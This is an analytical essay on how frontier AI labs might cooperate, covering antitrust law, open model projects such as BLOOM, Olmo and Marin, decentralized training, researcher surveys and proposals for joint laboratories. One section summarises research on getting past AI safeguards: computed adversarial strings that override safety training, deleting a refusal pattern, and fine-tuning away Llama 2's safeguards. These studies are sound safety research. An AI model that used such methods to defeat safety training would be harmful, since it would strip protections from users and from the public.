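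Felstead agrees with OpenAI that the labs can probably already cooperate legally on tests and incident reports, but he worries that uncertainty will deter them, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. Private parties can sue as well as the government, and those that win can normally collect three times their losses. OpenAI's confidence would be much harder to justify for a joint pause.

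Felstead surveys several ways to make cooperation safer:

- **Extend a law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees the rule of reason for contracts to do research together, and lets partners who notify the government avoid triple damages. It leaves out agreements that limit output. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
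- **Copy a law on cybersecurity.** Since 2015, companies have been able to share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models.
- **Write new guidelines.** In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The old ones contained "safety zones" for partners with no more than 20% of a market, or for research that at least three independent rivals could match. Those limits would probably exclude the leading AI labs, so new guidelines would have to mention safety research explicitly. They wouldn't stop private lawsuits.
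- **Ask in advance.** A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Department of Justice and ask how it would respond.

Congress has considered something like the cybersecurity option. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, about cyber and biological threats, and about Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September, a person familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. As Bloomberg describes it, the exemption would protect the exchange of findings, the kind of cooperation that needs protection least. Labs that wanted to slow down together would still face the same legal risk.

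### Who writes the rules

A broader exemption could do harm. If labs could lawfully delay products together whenever they mentioned safety, they might also delay a cheap model that threatened their profits. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was meant to protect the public or profits, because the labs would hold the evidence of danger.

Standards can protect established companies even when nobody intends it. If the required tests and audits cost $5 million per model, that is 0.1% of the cost of a $5 billion model but half the cost of a $10 million one. Standards that assume a company can withdraw a model after release would also exclude developers of open-weight models.

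Companies have abused safety standards deliberately, too. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings, which would compete with steel ones. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. This kind of abuse is hard to spot because the stated safety concern can be reasonable, as was the steel companies' argument that plastic pipes might give off toxic fumes in a fire.

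The three labs planning the Standards Authority are among the companies with most to gain from strict entry rules, so they would have a conflict of interest in deciding who else may enter the race. Their standards could still be good. The labs know more than almost anyone about how frontier models fail, and in most theoretical models of a race, having fewer competitors makes it less dangerous. They could reduce the conflict by exempting weak models from the most expensive tests and by giving votes to smaller developers and independent researchers. Nuclear utilities had less of this problem when they founded INPO, because they had local monopolies.

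## Open and distributed AI projects

Frontier labs cooperate mainly on tests and standards, but volunteers, universities and non-profits have built whole language models together, usually with far less money.

### From EleutherAI to BLOOM

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted a public version of GPT-3, which OpenAI let people use but not download. The group assembled the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and in February 2022 released a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. EleutherAI couldn't train a model that large because it depended on chips lent by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave.

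BigScience, a year-long project organised by the company Hugging Face, built a language model about as large as GPT-3. More than 1,000 researchers signed up and split into about 30 working groups, which handled tasks such as choosing the training text, respecting its owners' rights and testing the model. The model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. The researchers trained it for about three and a half months in 2022 on 384 chips in a French public supercomputer, using a computing grant worth about €3 million.

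About half a dozen Hugging Face employees ran the model's training, with help from engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and the supercomputing centre. Having a thousand members helped most with work that was easy to divide, such as finding and checking text in dozens of languages.

BLOOM's training used about a quarter more computing power than GPT-3's had two years earlier, yet BLOOM scored below the original GPT-3 in Stanford's HELM tests, and far below OpenAI's newer models. The tests were mostly in English, which made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text, so the scores understate what it could do.

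BLOOM was also trained on too little text. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's training began, DeepMind published evidence that models of this size needed several times more text than developers were using. If DeepMind had shared this a few months earlier, BigScience could have used the same grant to train a smaller and better model.

### Olmo

In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. The best-known open-source series is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code, training logs and intermediate versions (Interconnects, *Olmo 3*).

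When he left Ai2 in 2026, Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that many graduate students build on Olmo but that it is far from the frontier, even among models of its size. He thinks open methods for *post-training*, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, are falling further behind.

Money may help. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open models, and the first computers from the award were running by May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Ai2 released new training software in October, but its announcements from September to November include no new Olmo language model.

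### Marin's public log

Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, publishes its research as it happens. Anyone can follow the experiments and arguments on GitHub and Discord. In the talk abstract *Marin*, Liang (2026) argues that this openness reveals process knowledge that even open-source releases leave out.

Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. One person kept its 32-billion-parameter successor running on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). That person struggled with unstable training and borrowed chips that could be withdrawn at any moment. Marin then joined Open Athena, a non-profit chaired by David Siegel, who has argued that closing the field is harmful. Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*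 (2026).

The Marin team publicly predicts the result of each big training run before it starts. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that one forecast, based on smaller runs that used 300 times less computing power, came within 0.2% of a model's final error at predicting text. A public forecast makes it hard to hide a disappointing run. But average error on text is much easier to predict than whether a model will acquire a dangerous skill.

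Marin also publishes failures that a company would probably keep to itself. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a setting that looked fine until the team raised the learning rate (how much a model changes at each step) by 20%. The largest disturbances then grew from about 6 times the typical size to about 60 times. Other developers who read this can avoid the same mistake.

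Until recently, outsiders mostly watched Marin's work. Feuer (2026) says in *Post-Training in the Open* that Marin's Snowball model, released in October 2026, was the first with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

Marin's largest model finished its initial training on 5 November 2026. It has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the run depended on a gift of computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Nvidia also helps to pay for Olmo. Both projects are therefore independent of the frontier labs but still tied to Nvidia, which sells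 those labs their chips.

### Public money in Europe

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens and left out data from websites whose owners had objected. The Swiss have since formed an alliance with Stanford that includes shared computing and exchanges of researchers, according to Stanford HAI.

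The European Union's main project, OpenEuroLLM, began in 2025 with about 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million. The project's members also help other groups build open training data on public supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU, the body that runs those machines. It makes sense for a public project to build such datasets, since everyone can use them and no single company has much reason to pay for them.

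### Konwinski's commons so far

Konwinski's call for a research commons came out of Open Frontier, a one-day meeting that his Laude Institute convened in San Francisco. Heath describes the meeting in *The AI frontier is closing*.

The institute's most visible products are grants and tools. Laude Institute's *Slingshots // THREE* (2026) announces support for 13 projects from 12 institutions. An earlier round, described in Laude Institute's *Slingshots // TWO*, included Harbor, a framework Konwinski helped develop for testing AI agents. Marin built part of its post-training software on Harbor, so at least one open project is already saving another some work.

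A larger programme, Moonshots, gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to compete for a $10 million award. The NSF is contributing $17.25 million. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, objects that the programme resembles a start-up accelerator and favours topics that industry likes. The award is at most 1% of what Konwinski says a new frontier model costs. Nothing on this scale could pay for such a model, though it is also too early to expect one, since Konwinski published his essay only in July 2026.

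### Training one model in many places

Open projects could in principle get more computing power by combining chips that different people own. The difficulty is that ordinary training needs constant communication:

1. Every group of chips holds a copy of the model and reads different text.
2. Each works out how it would adjust every parameter.
3. The groups average their adjustments and all make the same change.
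4. They repeat this, often more than 100,000 times.

One set of adjustments to a model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes. The cables inside a data centre can carry that in seconds, but a one-gigabit internet connection needs 19 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 exchanges would take more than three and a half years.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, makes the exchanges rare. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then average their total changes and start again from a shared model. In the same example, the time spent sending data falls to under three days.

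The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and an average of very different copies can be worse than any one of them would have been with regular exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central weakness. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the trade-off on a small model over slow connections. When eight sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, their chips were busy only 36% of the time. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2.

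The largest training run by independent participants is Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026. More than 20 contributors took part through a cryptocurrency network, and each needed at least eight top-end data-centre chips. They exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps, which cut the data sent more than 146-fold, according to TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*. The model scores 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, roughly the level of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023.

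All these projects use far less computing power than a frontier lab. The comparison below estimates their training compute with a standard rule of thumb, six calculations per active parameter per token, and uses an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | How many times more computing power Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 1,300 |
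| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 500 |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 200 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 80 |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably wider.

BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) says that the computing power used in decentralised training runs is growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold at the frontier, and that the gap could close within a few years. At those rates, a 1,000-fold gap would take about five years to close. BlockEden sells blockchain services, and growth from a tiny base rarely stays that fast.

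The frontier labs can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could link data centres near different power plants and run them as one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) shows that Google is still developing DiLoCo. Better distributed training might therefore help small groups without narrowing the gap between them and the frontier labs.

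Decentralized training could also make AI harder to regulate. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* points out that many proposals for monitoring AI rely on large training runs being concentrated in places that are easy to find. A pause agreed by the big labs would be less effective if scattered groups could continue without them.

### Competitors who publish

China's open-weight developers compete for users and staff and have no joint project, but they publish many of their methods and use their rivals'. Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 model on DeepSeek's V3, and Zhipu built DeepSeek's technique for handling long texts with less computation into GLM-5.

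The exchange also crosses borders. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published a training method called Muon in 2024. Moonshot worked out how to use it on large models and published its findings, and Marin used a version of Muon for its 535-billion-parameter model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American start-up, cites designs by DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi.

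According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), all the leading open-weight models came from China by February 2026. Before then, Meta's Llama models had usually led.

This is the best current evidence that competing firms can exchange capability findings and still keep investing. It doesn't show how much the exchange helps them keep up. American labs have accused several of these firms of distilling their models, which would also help. The firms mostly keep their training data private, and some are adding conditions to their licences. Moonshot, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million by running Kimi K3 for others.

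### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the lag behind the best closed models:

| Published | What Epoch measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

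The longer lags in autumn 2026 come from narrower tests, so they don't prove that the gap between open and closed models is growing. The lag used to be even longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

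The gap between the labs' best models and open ones is larger than it appears if the labs' unreleased models are as strong as their staff say. Even so, if a lab held a model back for six months of safety work, anyone might be able to download an equally capable one by the end of that time.

### What outsiders have found

Outsiders can test a closed model by asking it questions, but some discoveries require access to a model's weights or training data. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that override a model's safety training. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. Publishing the work revealed this shared weakness to both the companies and the public.

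In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open chat models, refusals of harmful requests depended largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Deleting the pattern mostly stopped the refusals. Safety researchers learned from this how shallow the protection was, and other people gained a quick way to remove it.

When training data is public, outsiders can examine it, which they can't do with a closed lab's data. Because EleutherAI had published the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-J, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues could compare the model's output with its training data. They found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the dataset. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse among those linked from LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. Its makers withdrew it and later released a cleaned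 version.

Perhaps the most useful result for open models came from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. They filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the training text, then trained models on it from scratch. Because the models had never learned this knowledge, retraining them to be harmful was much harder. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe filtering as ten times more effective against such retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt.

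Researchers who download a model's weights also know that their copy will not change while they study it. A company can change a model it hosts without telling users. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competitor, then reversed the policy after complaints.

### Misuse and missing safeguards

In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from versions of Llama 2 for less than $200 each, while keeping most of the models' abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have since tried to make open models harder to alter this way, but that people can still disable the safeguards by retraining the models on harmful examples. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it.

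The clearest harm from open models so far is their use to make child sexual abuse images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found almost 3,000 illegal AI-made images on one forum for abusers, who mainly used open image models.

For language models, much of the evidence concerns what people could do with them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Open weights removed the chance to catch an attacker by monitoring the model's use, or to cut that person off. But they didn't create the danger, because closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level of cyber skill six or seven months earlier.

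For this reason, many people judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what existing models make possible. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive small increases in risk can still add up to a large one.

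### Open weights without open research

A model's weights and the research behind it carry different risks because they are useful to different people. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs only the weights, while a rival lab benefits more from the data, code and record of failed experiments.

The safety benefits also depend on which parts of a model a lab shares. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal activity and the training data to trace a fault to its source. The lab doesn't always have to publish either one. It could let approved researchers examine the weights on its own computers, or release the model to gradually larger groups. That would allow much of the same research without an irreversible release, but the lab would decide who gets approved, which is what Konwinski objects to.

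The open projects Olmo and Marin release almost everything, and they add little risk, mainly because stronger open-weight models already exist. If an open project reached the frontier, that reason would no longer apply, and the project would have to decide whether to keep publishing its weights.

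## What researchers and lab leaders want

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask when machines will match people and how badly that might go. They seldom ask whether labs should publish more or cooperate, and hardly ever whether researchers want a joint laboratory. Interviews, open letters and lab leaders' statements provide some evidence on these questions, but they come from people who chose to speak up and often have a stake in the answer.

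### What the surveys asked

The survey that deals most directly with publication dates from autumn 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned researchers whose papers had appeared at two leading machine-learning conferences. They got 524 replies, a response rate of 17%, and published the results in 2021. Of the respondents, 68% thought AI safety deserved a higher priority, and 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Far more respondents said that researchers must always share a description of their methods than said they must always share the trained model. Labs still published routinely at the time, so the survey can't show what researchers think of today's secrecy.

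A newer survey of machine-learning researchers, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), found that 85–90% supported at least partly open review policies, and 25–40% supported fully open ones. However, the survey covered peer review, where openness doesn't make a company lose its lead.

The largest recent survey, from University College London, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, so frontier lab staff were at most a small minority.

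When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.9% of respondents named the concentration of power in a few hands and 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. The question allowed only one answer, so the other 96% may also worry about a few companies controlling AI. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the research team's earlier report on the same survey, lists concern about who sets the research agenda among its main findings.

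A survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, found that 82% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be publicly owned if private companies developed it. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

Opinion may since have moved towards caution. More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, only about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The 2023 question told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of losing to a rival. Because the two surveys asked different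 questions, the size of the shift is uncertain. Researchers who want slower progress might also want different things from the labs, such as merging, sharing more, or only limiting their pace.

### Researchers expect secrecy and want transparency

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four used to. Almost all of those interviewed, in August and September 2025, favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that AI must not cross.

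Many also expected labs to become more secretive. In 12 of the interviews, researchers said a lab might keep an AI that can do AI research to itself, because selling it would help competitors catch up. Ten mentioned that a lab might prefer to use its limited computing power for its own research. Ten also mentioned that labs need revenue to satisfy investors, which is a reason to sell access. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected advanced models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. In a stricter count of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

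There is very little direct evidence on views about a joint laboratory. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a panel of 19 people consulted about European AI policy in 2024. They were asked about a body like "an 'Intergovernmental Panel for Climate Change for AI' or a 'CERN for AI'", and were more divided on this than on investing in open-source AI. But the climate panel summarises other people's research, while CERN does its own, so it is unclear which the panellists had in mind.

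Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. In February 2026 the *Survey of AI safety leaders* questioned people attending a summit on existential risk. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 (73%) wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The figure in the London survey was 3.9%, though the questions also differed. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with each other.

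Surveys can show which arrangements researchers might accept or agree to work in, but not whether a joint lab would be safer, because nobody has worked in one at the frontier. They also provide little information about China, whose labs any worldwide plan would have to include. Only 8% of the London respondents who named a country worked in China, and the survey was in English. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts the same questions about risks and remedies. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but perhaps also some unexpected agreement.

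### A letter asking for brakes

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows that 267 signatories were anonymous. By September the total had passed 1,300, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter describes the signatories as employees of frontier AI companies, which is broader than Fudenberg and Koh's description of them as computer scientists.

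The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

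The statement is useful testimony about racing because its signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who know what their companies would do if a rival pressed ahead. It supports the race models' premise that competition puts labs that hold back at a disadvantage. It is also convenient for lab leaders, since it lets them blame the situation instead of their companies.

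The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown, more publishing or a shared laboratory. That probably made it easier to sign, and its signers disagree about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. The letter lists only supporters, so it doesn't show how many colleagues read it and declined.

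### Hassabis's CERN and Bengio's appeal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would like a joint project. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He said he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate as AGI approached. He imagined an international equivalent of CERN taking the "final steps" with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists.

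Hassabis added that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". The journalist Robert Wright observed that a pause was therefore easy to support, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. At Davos, Amodei also favoured a slower pace and had doubts similar to those of Hassabis. Later that year, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way.

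The timing is another weakness of Hassabis's idea. He would bring everyone together near the end, when each lab's secrets are most valuable and newcomers take the most time from people close to finishing. Labs that had never worked together would have to agree on staff, security and control when delay seemed most harmful. Starting with a smaller project years earlier would avoid some of this, but Hassabis himself says AGI is close.

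Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has given up on persuading the companies from inside. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions". In October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with preparing the next model for release.

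Bengio concedes that people have good reasons to stay at the labs, since staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. A lab's safety researchers can also object to a dangerous release before anyone outside knows about it, and if they leave, less worried people may replace them. For the opposing view, he quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Such employees may add little safety while making the company look more responsible than it is.

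Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it needs "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. If many researchers followed his advice, the field would have one more serious lab, though one with no shareholders and the aim of avoiding loss of control of AI.

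### Plans for a joint laboratory

"CERN for AI" can mean anything from a safety institute to the only organisation in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Four proposals cover most of the range:

- **A European laboratory.** The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed plan in January 2025. It wants Europe to spend €30–35 billion over the first three years on a laboratory that develops trustworthy general-purpose AI.
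- **A world monopoly.** Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. Its members would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI, while companies could go on building narrower systems. They deliberately left open how to make such a ban politically possible.
- **A pooled civilian project.** Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, set out his version in 2024. Many countries and companies would combine their resources in one civilian effort, possibly at several sites, to develop AI securely and in the interest of the whole world.
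- **A safety research body.** An essay published by Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, in 2024 considers an international organisation for problems that companies neglect, above all AI safety.

The table compares the designs on five points. For computing power and security, it lists what each would need to work, even if its proponents have not settled the details.

| | European laboratory | MAGIC | Brundage's project | Safety body |
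|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Frontier models and safety research | Frontier models, with safety first | Frontier models and safety research | Safety research |
| **Members** | EU countries and close partners | All states that sign | Many countries and companies | Many countries |
| **Exclusive?** | No | Yes, by law | One effort in place of several | No |
| **Computing power** | Its own frontier-scale cluster | Everything above a legal limit | Pooled by the members | Enough to study models, less than to build the largest |
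| **Security** | Strictest for the most sensitive work | Strong enough to stop any state from stealing a model | Nearly as strong as MAGIC's | Strict when it handles labs' unreleased models |

A laboratory's purpose determines most of its other requirements. If it builds frontier models, it needs billions for chips and has to guard the results. Studying only safety costs much less, but the laboratory then depends on companies for models worth studying.

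A joint laboratory could also be an alternative to a national one. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare an international laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by a single country. They draw lessons from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the sealed facilities where scientists handle the deadliest viruses, and discuss how a laboratory should respond if its work revealed a threat to global security. None of the rows above covers the last question. A laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability has to decide whom to tell, and its members may disagree.

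### What Europe has paid for

The European Commission has been more willing to invoke CERN than to fund a similar laboratory for AI. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared the idea to CERN. The gigafactories would supply computing power to companies and researchers working separately, and much of the money would have to come from private investors and national governments.

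The Commission's closest thing to a joint research institute is RAISE, a pilot it launched in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE links existing institutions, helps scientists use AI in their own fields, and supports research on AI itself. The Centre for Future Generations had asked for about 300 times as much money. The combined budgets of RAISE and OpenEuroLLM, the European language-model project, are tiny next to the cost of a single frontier model.

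LawZero's $200 million from two governments is more than the RAISE pilot's funding and has a clearer purpose. It is closer to Chatham House's idea than to Hassabis's, because the governments are paying for safety research without first agreeing on a treaty or on who owns the results. This suggests that a safety laboratory is easier to start than a joint frontier project, though LawZero's funding is still far less than the labs spend.

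### One more racer, or too much power

A joint laboratory that isn't exclusive may join the race, and most of the race models predict more danger with each extra competitor. Supporters can reply that a public laboratory doesn't have to compete for profit and, if it puts safety first, could make its private rivals more cautious, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found. But this depends on what its funders want. The Centre for Future Generations argues for its laboratory partly on the grounds that Europe needs to be competitive in AI, and a laboratory with that goal has to care whether its rivals get there first.

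The safety body avoids this problem because it doesn't build frontier models. But in 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues examined several kinds of international AI institution and warned that a joint safety project might draw researchers away from the labs where they could do the most good. Labs might also refuse to let it study their best models. Bengio would presumably welcome researchers leaving the labs. The lack of access is more serious, because safety researchers who can't study the strongest models could spend years on problems the labs have already moved past.

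MAGIC would end the race instead of joining it, if its members could enforce the ban. It would also put the world's most powerful technology under one organisation. Its defenders can answer that many governments would share control and the benefits, so no single country or company could take over. That safeguard depends on the voting rules. If every member has a veto, the project could stall, as ITER did when its partners disagreed over where to build it. If a majority can decide, an outvoted country has a reason to leave and start its own laboratory, taking experienced staff with it.

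The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes a way to avoid both dangers. Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Under the plan, the United States and China would keep separate projects but let each other see all their AI research. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, and could run any experiment that anyone else could. If one side disliked what the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

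This would preserve independent groups with the knowledge to criticise each other, which a merger might destroy. It is also close to the full sharing that slows the labs in Gan's model. But if the agreement collapsed, each country would know everything the other knew and neither would have much of a lead. Bostrom expects developers to skip safeguards in that situation. So the agreement would need to make leaving difficult or unattractive, as well as making cheating visible.

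### Theft and delay

A shared laboratory has to rely on other governments to vet some of its staff. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union, had come to America with the British delegation, and American officials had relied on Britain to check him. A laboratory with thirty member states would depend on vetting by thirty governments. Brundage answers that strong security is expensive, so it makes sense to pay for it once instead of at every lab. But Forethought pointed out that a single laboratory is also a more valuable target.

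Like a virus laboratory, a joint AI laboratory could use sealed rooms and strict rules about who may enter to protect a model while researchers test it. But several of its members might want to take the model home and use it, a risk that virus laboratories don't usually face from their own members.

The objection that a laboratory would take too long to set up is harder to answer. Supporters can point out that it could begin under existing European law, rent computing power while it builds its own, and hire people before its building is finished. Those steps would save years compared with negotiating a new treaty, but governments would still need time to agree on money, and the Commission's plans are still far from the think tank's. Delay does less harm to a safety laboratory than to one that tries to lead the field, since a good test for dangerous behaviour can still be useful if it arrives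 a year late.

### Inspection first

Many of these difficulties come from asking rivals to build something together, which inspection doesn't require. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons, without owning their reactors. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need a similar body for the most powerful AI projects.

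The best reason to start with inspection is that an exclusive laboratory like MAGIC would need it anyway. MAGIC's members could stop outside development only if somebody checked what other data centres were doing. Even without MAGIC, inspection would let labs verify each other's restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh find makes restraint easier to sustain.

A counterargument comes from March 1946, when a US government committee whose advisers included Oppenheimer concluded that inspection alone would not control nuclear weapons. The committee thought countries would have too much to gain from cheating, and that inspectors who did no research of their own wouldn't know what to look for. It recommended an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, which is the same idea MAGIC applies to AI. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United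 Nations that June, but the Soviet Union wouldn't accept it, and the arms race went ahead. Countries set up international inspections eleven years later because that was what they could agree on.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have had both successes and failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme close to sites they had been visiting, and the agency then sought wider powers. AI would be harder to inspect in some ways. Inspectors can count advanced chips, as they count fuel rods, but the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

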